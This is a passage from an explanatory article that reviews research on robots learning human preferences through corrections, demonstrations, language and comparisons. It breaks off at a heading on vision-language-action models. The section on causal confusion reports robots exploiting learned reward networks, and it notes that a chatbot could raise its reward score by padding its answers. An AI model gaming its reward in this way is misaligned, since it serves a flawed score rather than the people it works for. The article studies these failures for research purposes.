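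The robot uses β and the change in its features to estimate the probability p that the push was meant to correct something it tracks. To calibrate this estimate, the researchers told another 12 people what to correct and collected their pushes. The robot multiplies its usual update by p. If p is 0.1, a push that would have raised a weight by 0.2 raises it by 0.02.

In a further study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot tracked the relevant feature, the new rule did about as well as the ordinary one. When it didn't, the new rule kept the robot closer to the desired movement, and the robot's weights fluctuated less. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't feel that the robot was significantly better at understanding them or doing the task. This is unsurprising, because the robot had only avoided learning something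 false and still wasn't taking the cup's angle into account.

Ignoring a push is a poor response when the feature missing from the robot's model is a norm. An arm that doesn't track the laptop could ignore every attempt to push it away from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask for clarification instead.

A low β can also mean that the robot has the wrong model of the person. In the shelf task, the robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it over the whole path. The best path by that measure lowers the cup to the table immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so single demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot tracked the right feature. The robot found the right weights only when it combined all 12 demonstrations.

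A longer list of features makes detection harder, because some combination of weights will usually fit whatever the person does. The method also doesn't reliably reveal features that are irrelevant or too narrow, since both can fit past corrections well.

### Indifference or inattention?

Even when the robot tracks the right feature, the teacher may not have been thinking about it, and the robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether that person was indifferent to the laptop or just inattentive. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues explain why by giving each feature its own β:

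P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁ + β₂θ₂Φ₂ + …)

Each β now measures how much attention the teacher pays to one feature. Let feature 1 be the distance from the laptop. If β₁ is 0, then β₁θ₁Φ₁ is 0 whether the weight θ₁ is 0 or 5. A teacher who cares a lot about the laptop but is watching the cup therefore produces the same kind of demonstrations as an attentive teacher who doesn't care about the laptop at all, and more demonstrations of this kind wouldn't help the robot tell the two apart.

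The robot can at least work out which features are in doubt, because a feature the teacher controls tends to vary less across demonstrations than one they ignore. Passing the laptop at 29, 30 and 31 centimetres gives a variance of 1, while passing it at 10, 22 and 35 centimetres gives about 156.

What counts as a large variance depends on the feature. Merker and colleagues therefore simulated teachers who attended to each possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied when a teacher attended to it and when they didn't. The robot compares the real demonstrations with these records and uses Bayes' rule to find the most likely set of neglected features. When the scene contains distractors, a language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant, such as the distance from a fork, so that the robot doesn't waste the teacher's time asking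 about them.

Variance only shows which features are in doubt, so the robot then names one and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. A teacher who cares about the laptop should avoid it, while one who doesn't care has no reason to. When the robot learns the weights, it gives the new demonstrations a high β for the feature it asked about and a low β for the others. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

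#### The Franka study

In simulation, this method generally recovered the reward with fewer new demonstrations than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real Franka robot arm to carry a mug. Each person taught it under three conditions. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without any guidance. In another, it showed its current route first. In the third, an experimenter read aloud the robot's explanation, which was "I am uncertain how to handle" followed by the name of the feature. People gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, the distance from a person and the distance from the laptop.

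| Before the demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot showed its route | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Spoken explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The explanation improved the reward by about 2% of the full range from the worst to the best trajectory. It did significantly better than the other two methods, but workload and preference didn't differ significantly. People who liked seeing the robot's route said it gave them something concrete to fix.

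The improvement came mostly from how the robot used the demonstrations. When it treated demonstrations given after an explanation like any others, the reward fell by 0.017. When the researchers applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. In practice, though, that weighting is justified only if the robot knows what the person was focusing on, and people who had watched its route often picked the wrong feature.

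The robot's explanations changed how people taught. People paid less attention to features the robot hadn't mentioned. When the robot asked about the distance from a person, the mug's distance from the laptop varied more than three times as much between participants as it did without guidance. The wording also caused confusion. Some people took a question about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, while others kept the mug as far away as they could.

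The study didn't test whether the robot can tell indifference from inattention. The researchers told everyone to care about all four features, so nobody was indifferent, and the robot always named the feature that the earlier demonstrations had neglected. The robot might also never ask about a feature that few people care about, if the language model had already removed it as irrelevant.

### Repairing the list of features

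A robot that detects a missing feature still has to identify it. Peng and colleagues' method, ALGAE, gave a language model the teacher's demonstration and the route the robot currently ranked best, and asked which one feature best explained the difference. The model then wrote code to calculate that feature. The robot added the feature to its list, relearned how much weight to give each one, and planned a new route. The process repeated until the route was close enough to the demonstration.

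In the coffee task with the moved laptop, ALGAE scored 0.93. Asking the language model for all the relevant features at once scored 0.54, because the model listed many irrelevant ones. But when the preference was to keep the cup away from a person, ALGAE did no better than having the model write the whole reward function, and both scored 0.53.

In the simulations, Peng and colleagues used the true features to decide when a route was close enough, which nobody could do with a real user. ALGAE also never removes features it has added, so an irrelevant one stays on the list.

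#### One sentence, three edits

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* introduces FLEX, which edits the list of things the robot tracks based on what the person says. For example, the robot might be tracking its distance from a wooden bowl when the person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

In the ADD step, a language model checks whether the existing features already cover the correction. A feature about the bowl doesn't cover it, so the model proposes distance from the laptop as a new feature and writes the code for it.

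In the GENERALIZE step, the model summarises the intent behind the correction, which here is roughly to keep coffee from damaging electronic devices. It then checks whether it can widen any feature to match that intent. The robot has a list of properties for each object. The laptop is "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and a phone is "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". Both devices are "metal" and "electronic", but only "electronic" fits the intent, so the feature becomes the distance from electronic objects.

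In the MASK step, the model evaluates each feature separately and removes those that no longer matter, in this case the bowl. This step comes last so that the model evaluates the features in their final form.

The person's words determine which features count, and the robot then learns their weights from demonstrations. If the person says "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX ignores the part about how much further.

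#### How well the edits work

The researchers first tested FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid where a simulated robot had to avoid hot appliances or dangerous terrain. They built seven scenarios, one for each combination of edits, and compared FLEX with three alternatives, all using GPT-4o. ALGAE only added features, the second only removed features from a long starting list, and the third asked the model for an updated list. They scored the robot's behaviour from 0 (worst) to 1 (best possible).

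| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Removing only | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's own edits, so methods with only one kind of edit were bound to struggle. The comparison with the single-request method is more informative because that method could make any edit. Its scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, which suggests that splitting the job into steps makes the language model more reliable.

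Each step still goes wrong sometimes, with error rates of 8.6% for ADD, 5.7% for GENERALIZE and 3.8% for MASK in 105 separate trials of each. If those errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one. The high scores suggest that many of these errors do little harm.

The researchers then gave a simulated Franka arm five successive corrections in each of three tasks: carrying coffee near electronics, a lit candle near flammable objects, and a bowling ball near fragile ones. In the coffee task, the person first tells the robot by mistake to go near a bowl, then asks it to protect a laptop, and later tells it to ignore the bowl. Next, a phone appears in almost the same place as the laptop. A robot that tracks only the laptop still avoids both devices, so the person sees nothing wrong. The fault shows only in the last stage, when the laptop is gone and the arm carries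 the coffee over the phone.

FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept doing well as the scene changed. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

#### People's own words

Twelve people, five of whom had little or no experience with robots, then typed five corrections of their own for each of three methods. All twelve watched the movements in simulation for safety, because some of the alternative methods made the arm move erratically. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task, understanding what they wanted and not disturbing things that were already right. Compared with the method that only removed features, FLEX scored significantly higher only for understanding what they wanted. They didn't rate it significantly easier to use than either method.

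Separately, the researchers combined these typed corrections with expert demonstrations from a real Franka arm. FLEX had learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence. This shows that FLEX can handle imprecise wording, but nobody has yet used it to correct a real arm and watched the arm respond.

The study also used preferences that a language model would predict, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, if someone who wants their coffee on an electric cup warmer says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the arm may treat the warmer as another device to avoid. FLEX doesn't check with the person before it widens a feature. It is therefore better suited to widely shared norms than to personal tastes, while the reverse is true of most other methods for teaching robots.

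FLEX also needs a correct list of object properties. In these experiments, the researchers specified that a phone is electronic, but a robot in a home would have to recognise the phone first. They tested only rigid objects and slow movements, and they expect some features of faster tasks or soft materials to be hard to put into words.

### When a neural network finds its own features

Roboticists can fit a neural network to comparisons, as chatbot companies do, instead of listing features. But the network may rely on something that only happened to coincide with good behaviour in its training data.

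*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this in three simulated tasks, with more than 52,000 computer-generated comparisons for each. In one task, a robot arm fed a person with a spoon. The network correctly predicted 97.6% of the comparisons in a test set. But a robot trained on the network's scores sometimes moved the spoon behind the person's head, and it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

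One number is enough to reproduce the mistake. Let d be the distance of the spoon in front of the mouth, in centimetres. The right reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. In most of the training movements, the spoon approached from the front, where −d gives the same reward (both give −5 at d = 5). But 5 centimetres behind the mouth, where d = −5, the right reward is still −5, while −d gives +5. A robot that maximises −d will therefore move the spoon past the mouth and keep going.

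The other two tasks went even worse. In one, a simple arm had to reach a target, and the network predicted 96.6% of the test comparisons correctly. But the trained robot folded its arm and spun, and it succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% when trained on the true reward. In the other, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The network predicted 92.8% of the comparisons correctly, but the robot succeeded in only 1.3% of attempts, compared with 97% when trained on the true reward.

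The test scores were misleading because the test comparisons came from the same kinds of movement as the training data. Reinforcement learning then pushed the robot towards whatever the network scored highest, including movements that no comparison had covered. The usual RLHF penalty for straying from the original model should limit this problem in chatbots. When Tien and colleagues tried a penalty for leaving the training data, the robot did even worse. They blame the extra network that calculated the penalty, because the robot could exploit that network too.

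They found that missing, irrelevant and badly defined features also cause problems for neural networks. In the reaching task, the more irrelevant measurements they gave the network, the worse the robot did. In a separate feeding experiment, the robot succeeded in 97% of attempts when the network had information about the food, but in only 4% when it didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network solved the problem, but performance rose sharply when they supplied a ready-made feature for whether the robot had scratched the itch.

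Language models have the same weakness. According to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), reward models can base their scores on the length or style of an answer, neither of which makes it better. A chatbot could then raise its score by padding its answers.

#### Removing accidental cues

Better-chosen comparisons may help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, gave a simulated agent a glass of water that rippled as it moved. Agents that walked to the goal and stopped there ended up with still water, so a network could learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. An agent trained on that reward could then stop anywhere. The researchers' method picks the most informative attempts and has the person place each one in a ranking, which shows how it compares with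 every attempt already there. The method had the highest average score in five of six tasks, but the evidence was fairly weak because there were only five runs per task.

Another option is to rebalance the training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that copied demonstrations of pulling a book from a shelf. It had to pull horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Most of the horizontal pulls in the training data had a white background, and the robot came to associate white backgrounds with pulling horizontally. A method called Cupid identified the demonstrations responsible for the robot's failures. After the researchers used this to rebalance the data, the robot succeeded in 84% of attempts. A rival method wrongly identified the book on top as the cause. This robot copied actions instead of learning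 a reward, so the result may not apply to networks trained on comparisons.

The most direct solution is to ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for some toys. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, the network can't distinguish a preference for size from a preference for colour. A short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", shows that the person is choosing by size.

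The method turns both the trajectory and the reason into lists of numbers, called vectors. It splits the trajectory's vector into a part that points in the same direction as the reason's vector and a part at right angles to it. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, size and redness, and the reason's vector points along size. The trajectory with the large red box is (3, 2), and the one with the small blue box is (1, 0). The network is trained so that the difference in size, 3 against 1, explains the person's choice. The stricter of the method's two versions also trains the network to give redness no influence. The network should then rank a large blue box above a small red one.

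In simulated tasks, this made the learned reward up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when the researchers swapped the colours, and robots performed up to twice as well on new tasks. The method depends on people giving a reason that identifies the right feature. A teacher who says only "I liked that route better" gives the robot no more information than the comparison did.

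## Making the lesson a two-way exchange

Most of the methods so far treat a person's actions as evidence for the robot to collect. But people may act differently when they know a robot is learning from them. Someone guiding the coffee arm might swing it much wider around the laptop than they would if they were carrying the cup themselves, to make it clear that the cup should stay away from the laptop. They could teach even better if they knew what the robot had already learned, so the robot needs a way to show them.

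### A game with one score

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives this exchange a mathematical form. In its game, the human and the robot both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and they share one reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H is the human's action and a_R is the robot's action. As before, only the human knows θ. The robot has a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ.

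In the game, the robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, which doesn't require it to share the human's desires. A robot that watches people in the morning may infer that they want coffee, and it should help them get it without wanting coffee itself. Learning θ makes the robot better at maximising the human's reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn and ask questions, without a designer having to reward these behaviours separately.

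The researchers proved that the two players can choose their best actions from the current state and the robot's belief, without keeping the whole history of the game. This makes the problem far smaller than most games with hidden information, though it is still hard to solve. The solution assumes that the human and the robot agreed on perfectly matched strategies before the game began, which they admit is unrealistic.

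#### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's main example, a person first chooses to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone doing the job as well as possible would make two staples. A robot that expects people to work this way would conclude that θ is below 0.5. The average of those values is 0.25, at which 90 staples would be worth 67.5 and 50 of each would be worth 50. The robot therefore makes 90 staples, but to this person they are worth only 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is 0.5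 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50.

| Person makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 in their own work but gains 4.1 from the robot's, so performing a task as well as possible is not always the best way to teach it.

Whether a person should teach this way depends on θ. Making two staples leads to a total of 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. Making one of each is therefore better when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.554). Someone who was only trying to make the most valuable items themselves, without teaching the robot, would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

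The example proves that the best way to perform a task can differ from the best way to teach it, but not that the difference is usually large. If every value of θ is equally likely, only about 11% of people gain by teaching, and the average gain across everyone is 0.27 on a total of 69.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which a human steered a robot around a grid before the robot took over. In their illustrated example, an expert demonstration went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstration visited both of the good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, robots lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. However, the simulated human knew exactly how the robot learned, which few real teachers do.

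In the same simulation, the robot learned best when it assumed the human was only moderately reliable (a middling β in the noisily rational model). A robot that expects perfection predicts the same path for many different reward functions, so the human can't show it which one is right.

The people who train chatbots have less opportunity to teach this way. A rater in RLHF usually compares answers that someone else selected, and doesn't see what the reward model has learned so far.

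### Reading an action as a lesson

If people act in order to teach, a robot can learn more by interpreting their actions as teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) calls such a person *pedagogic* and such a robot *pragmatic*. A robot can use the same kind of reasoning to work out what "stay away from the laptop" means by considering what else the person could have said.

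In their model, the human chooses actions by a version of the noisily rational formula:

P(a_H) ∝ exp(βQ(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

Q is the total reward the pair can expect if the human takes action a_H now, and b is the robot's current belief. Q depends on b, so an action that corrects the robot's mistake scores higher because a better-informed robot will be more help later. The human in this model teaches only when it helps get the job done.

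The robot puts the same formula into Bayes' rule to update its belief. This is circular, because an action's value depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on its value. Fisac and colleagues deal with this by working backwards from the last step of the task. At each step, they look for a way of acting and a way of interpreting that are consistent with each other.

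#### Soup or salad

In one example, a human and a robot prepare a meal together, and the human can't or won't say whether it is soup or salad. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast.

The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. On the second turn, the human waits. A *literal* robot assumes that people act as if it already knew their goal. If it did, someone who wanted salad could just as well wait and leave the spinach to the robot, so the robot learns very little from the wait. A *pragmatic* robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that goal clear, so the human probably wants soup.

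Suppose, for illustration, that the robot puts the probability that a person wants salad at 80%, and soup at 20%. The person then waits. If the robot assumes people are equally likely to wait whichever meal they want, its estimate for salad stays at 80%. If it assumes they wait 10% of the time when they want salad and 90% of the time when they want soup, the same action changes the estimate. Salad gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and soup gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so soup's share of the total rises from 20% to 69%.

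Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the pair would cook the right meal when there were four recipes:

| How reliably the human chooses | Human performs, robot is literal | Human teaches, robot is pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always chooses the best action | 71% | 100% |

These gains are impressive, but they came from a simulated human who behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted and always knew what the robot believed. Even under these conditions, the human's and robot's strategies can match in more than one way. If a person has red and blue buttons for requesting red and blue objects, pressing blue for red and red for blue would work just as well, provided the robot expects it. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but the mathematics doesn't favor it over the reverse.

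*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) dropped the assumption that the human knows the robot's belief. Its simulated human keeps 100 guesses about that belief and gives more weight to those that better predict the robot's actions. This method did better than three alternatives, both in a similar kitchen and on a grid.

In a separate kitchen test, the human's picture of the robot's belief eventually became accurate when the human's β was 1 or more, and this happened fastest at β = 10. But the robot ended up more confident of the human's true preference at β = 5. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational humans choose fewer instructive actions. A teacher can therefore know what a robot believes without having corrected it. Agreement took between 80 and 260 steps, far more than most people would tolerate.

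### When the robot misjudges its teacher

The main objection to all this is that a robot with the wrong model of its teacher will draw the wrong conclusions, and every model of a person is wrong to some extent. Pragmatic robots are especially vulnerable to this problem because they infer more from each action.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows the pavement is fine. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking uses it half the time, while a person who is teaching always uses it, to show that it's allowed. If grass isn't allowed, both stick to the pavement.

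Suppose the robot thinks grass is equally likely to be forbidden or allowed, and then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot raises the probability that grass is forbidden to 67%, while a pragmatic robot raises it to 100%. If the person was only walking, the pragmatic robot becomes certain of something it had little evidence for. A literal robot watching someone who is teaching makes the opposite mistake and ends up less certain than it could have been.

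Milli and Dragan proved that the first mistake is never better than the second in any game where the human and the robot share a score. The proof has three steps:

- With a teaching human, a pragmatic robot scores at least as well as a literal one, because pragmatic reading is by definition the best response to teaching.
- With a literal robot, a teaching human scores at least as well as one who isn't teaching, because the teaching is an attempt to improve on ordinary behaviour with that robot.
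- With a human who isn't teaching, a literal robot scores at least as well as a pragmatic one, because literal reading is the best response to that human.

A literal robot paired with a human who is teaching therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot paired with a human who isn't. The second step of the argument assumes that people's attempts to teach don't backfire.

The test used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid towards a goal. The grid's tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player points. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the other also earned a bonus based on how well another person did after watching them. People in the second group often visited several safe colours, or looped around on safe tiles, to show that the tiles were safe.

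As the proof predicted, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But even when people were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot's guesses were slightly less accurate than the literal robot's, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that people varied, and the pedagogic model better described only 70% of those meant to be teaching. In simulations, this much variation lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. That explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have been more accurate than the literal one. The participants also thought they were teaching a person, and might have taught a robot differently.

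#### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to fix this with a more accurate model of people, which mixed the two kinds of behaviour. It predicted people's actions much better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve.

They illustrate this with a small example in which people with one of two goals perform nine actions. Six of the actions reveal the person's goal under either of two models. The other three are the same ambiguous action, performed once by someone with the first goal and twice by people with the second. Model A predicts the six clear actions better but assigns the two goals equal odds when it sees the ambiguous one. Model B predicts the clear actions less well but correctly assigns two-to-one odds in favour of the second goal for the ambiguous one.

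Model A gives the nine actions four times the probability that model B does, but it gives the correct set of goals a probability of only 12.5%, compared with about 15% for model B. (The paper prints a figure equal to about 10% for model B, which would make model A better on both measures, but its table gives 15%.) Model A is better at predicting actions whose meaning was never in doubt, which doesn't help a robot infer what someone wants.

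#### How much error is too much?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general limit on how much errors in the human model can distort the inferred weights. They first found that when actions are continuous, as a robot arm's are, a model can be as close as you like to a person's real behaviour in every situation and still lead to weights that are badly wrong. The squared error can exceed half the largest possible value, even if the person's recorded actions were the ones they were most likely to take.

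Such a case, however, requires a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the recorded actions and almost nowhere else. For example, the person might have an unusual liking for passing the laptop at 31.7 centimetres but not at 31.6 or 31.8. Real people are unlikely to be like this.

Their second result excludes such people by assuming that the probability of each action changes smoothly with the weights and has a single peak (technically, that it is *strongly log-concave*). The expected error then has a limit:

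expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is the average difference between the person's real choices and the model's, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The constant c is larger when an action's probability falls more steeply as the weights move away from the peak. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.4, and halving D halves this limit.

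Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that break this assumption, even though it seems natural. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate better won't switch them to vanilla. A coffee arm could also face a problem that breaks the assumption. Suppose the direct route and the widest detour both start straight ahead, while a moderate detour starts with a left turn. As a person's concern for the laptop grows, starting straight ahead goes from likely to unlikely and back to likely.

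Hong and colleagues also ran experiments on grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, using simulated biases and demonstrations from real people. Small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward when the assumption was likely to hold.

This is a good reply to the claim that reward learning is hopeless without a perfect model of people, but it is less reassuring about any particular robot. The formula sets an upper limit on the error, and the actual error can grow while that limit shrinks, so the formula can be consistent with Milli and Dragan's example. The formula also assumes that the data identify a single correct set of weights, which they don't if the teacher wasn't paying attention to the laptop. Even a small error in the weights can lead to bad behavior on a new table, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

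Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier to teach, rather than giving robots increasingly elaborate theories about their teachers.

### Showing the teacher what the robot has learned

A robot is easier to teach if the teacher can see what it has understood. A robot that names a feature it is unsure about, as in Merker and colleagues' study, shows some of what it has understood, but it also takes over part of the lesson. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), the teacher stayed in charge, and the robot indicated where it expected each object to go when the teacher picked it up to put away. A light on the table could similarly help someone guiding the coffee arm by showing where the arm expects the cup to go next.

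They first tried this online with 87 people, who taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects near the bins belonged in the closest one, while objects further away belonged in the bin of the same shape. Everyone taught once without feedback and once with it. There were three kinds of learner, and each person taught only one kind:

- **No strong expectations.** Feedback didn't improve the learning, but people judged more accurately what the character knew.
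- **A strong initial belief that everything goes in the closest bin.** People used more of the distant objects as examples, and the character learned better.
- **No way of taking shape into account.** The character couldn't learn the second rule. With feedback, people gave more examples before they stopped, and its performance got worse, but they overestimated it less.

The last case is again the problem of the missing feature. Feedback can't supply that feature, but it lets the teacher see that more examples aren't helping.

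The researchers then repeated the second case with a real PR2 robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. Of 17 participants, nine understood what the head movement meant, and the robot learned better only from them. The other eight thought it was looking at the object or nodding. Everyone first taught without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. However, those eight had just as much practice and didn't improve.

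#### The scout game

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, used a browser game to test communication in both directions at once. A human commander had to get three simulated robot scouts across an unknown 20-by-20-tile map, from one corner to the opposite one. On the way, the scouts could pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources.

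The researchers gave each player a set of values, expressed as percentages showing how much each goal mattered. The scouts didn't know these percentages and began with an estimate of 25% for each goal. In each round, every scout proposed a route and the player accepted or rejected it. If the player rejected a proposal, the scout used the updated estimates to choose a new route without asking again, so the player couldn't steer it by rejecting every route except the one they wanted.

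The scouts learned from this feedback in two ways. First, they assumed that a player was more likely to accept a proposal if it served the player's values. Second, they used a simple form of pragmatic reading, which assumes that the player is teaching. They worked out how each of the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no answers would have changed their estimate of the player's values. They then moved the estimate further in the direction that set the player's actual answers apart from the alternatives.

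The scouts always proposed the routes they currently thought best, even when another proposal would have taught them more. A player who sees a route that ignores every suspicious device can tell that the scouts don't think devices matter. The researchers also worried that the scouts would look unreliable if they proposed routes because they were unsure of them.

The researchers randomly divided the players, all psychology students, into three groups. One group saw only the proposals. Another also got a brief explanation of each route's main benefit, such as saving time. The third got a full explanation that also covered what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimate of the player's values was changing. Of the 167 students who started the game, the researchers excluded 19 who failed attention checks and 13 whose results were outliers, leaving 135, or 45 per group.

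The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which compares two rankings. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the scouts' estimate and the player's values (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| When the scouts' estimate settled | 25% of the game | 25% | 25% |
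| When players' understanding of the scouts settled | No improvement | 75% | 50% |
| Average playing time | 21 minutes | 23 minutes | 32 minutes |

The scouts settled on an estimate of the player's values about a quarter of the way through the game, after roughly four of about 16 rounds, or 12 yes-or-no answers. Players with full explanations took about half the game to understand what the scouts had learned. Players without explanations understood this no better at the end than at the start, even though they had watched the scouts the whole time.

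The scouts learned quickly but not very precisely. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.5 means they put about 75% of the six possible pairs of the four goals in the right order. A τ of 0.2 means about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Explanations clearly helped the scouts learn, since the scouts in all three groups used the same learning method. The experiment can't show whether treating the players as teachers helped, because no group played with scouts that took the answers literally.

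Full explanations gave players a better understanding of the scouts than brief ones did, but the scouts learned about equally well from both groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest that players may have been too busy to attend to the details, or that accepting and rejecting was too crude a way to use them. For teaching alone, a brief explanation seems better, because the full one made the game nearly ten minutes longer. Someone deciding whether to leave a robot unsupervised might still want the full one.

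The three groups didn't differ in how much they trusted the scouts. This may be because the scouts were certain to reach their destination, so nobody had much reason to distrust them.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers identified outliers by how well the values aligned, the outcome they were measuring, and removed more people from the full-explanation group (seven) than from the other two (four and two). People were also teaching values that the researchers had chosen for them, as in Losey and colleagues' studies of pushing. The percentages had to add up to 100, so they could express trade-offs but not absolute limits.

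### When teachers see learning that isn't there

A robot's behavior can also mislead its teacher. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, point out that teachers can't look inside a robot, so they judge from its behavior whether it is learning. People are used to pupils who change during a lesson, but many robots update only after the lesson ends, and some used in experiments never update.

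Dallas and colleagues propose a scale for how closely teaching and learning are linked. At the lowest level, the robot learns nothing from the interaction. At the next level, it updates once, after all the teaching, and at the level above that, it updates after each attempt or part of the task. At the highest level, it updates continuously. Many systems combine several of these levels. For example, a coffee arm might adjust its grip from moment to moment but learn about the laptop only overnight.

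They started from the 195 works that Baraka and colleagues cited in defining the field, and found 20 that fitted their criteria. For each of these studies, they recorded how the robot actually learned and how its learning would have looked to the teacher.

In three studies, the robot's gaze or scripted responses led people to adapt their teaching by exaggerating their movements and changing their timing, even though the robot wasn't learning. In one of these studies, the robot's gaze gave the impression that it was learning continuously. None of the 20 studies used a robot that relied on continuous learning alone, although a few combined it with occasional feedback from the teacher.

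When a robot instead collects every demonstration first and learns later, teachers can't see what it still lacks, and they tend to repeat themselves. In one study, when a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, people considered variety more important and gave more varied examples, even though the robot wasn't learning in between.

Dallas and colleagues describe their analysis as preliminary. They compared studies with different robots and tasks, so other differences between the studies could explain some of the patterns. But their findings suggest a problem for pragmatic robots in particular. If a person exaggerates a detour because the coffee arm's head movement made it look puzzled, the arm may take the exaggeration as a sign of how much the laptop matters.

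*Teaching is a Process* (2026) raises a related problem with models of teachers. Researchers usually develop these models from sessions in which people teach an imperfect robot and adapt to its weaknesses, so the models may describe how people cope with a poor learner instead of how they would choose to teach. The study aims to observe which teaching decisions people make when they watch robots learn, before they have had to adapt to one. If people adapt a lot, a robot's model of its teacher will also go out of date as the robot improves.

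## Teaching large pretrained robot models

Most of the robots described so far had a reward function with a short list of weights, so a person could change the weight on distance from the laptop with a single push. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, have no such list. People teach them mainly by taking over the controls, and sometimes by comparing whole runs or writing rules.

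### From a language model to a robot

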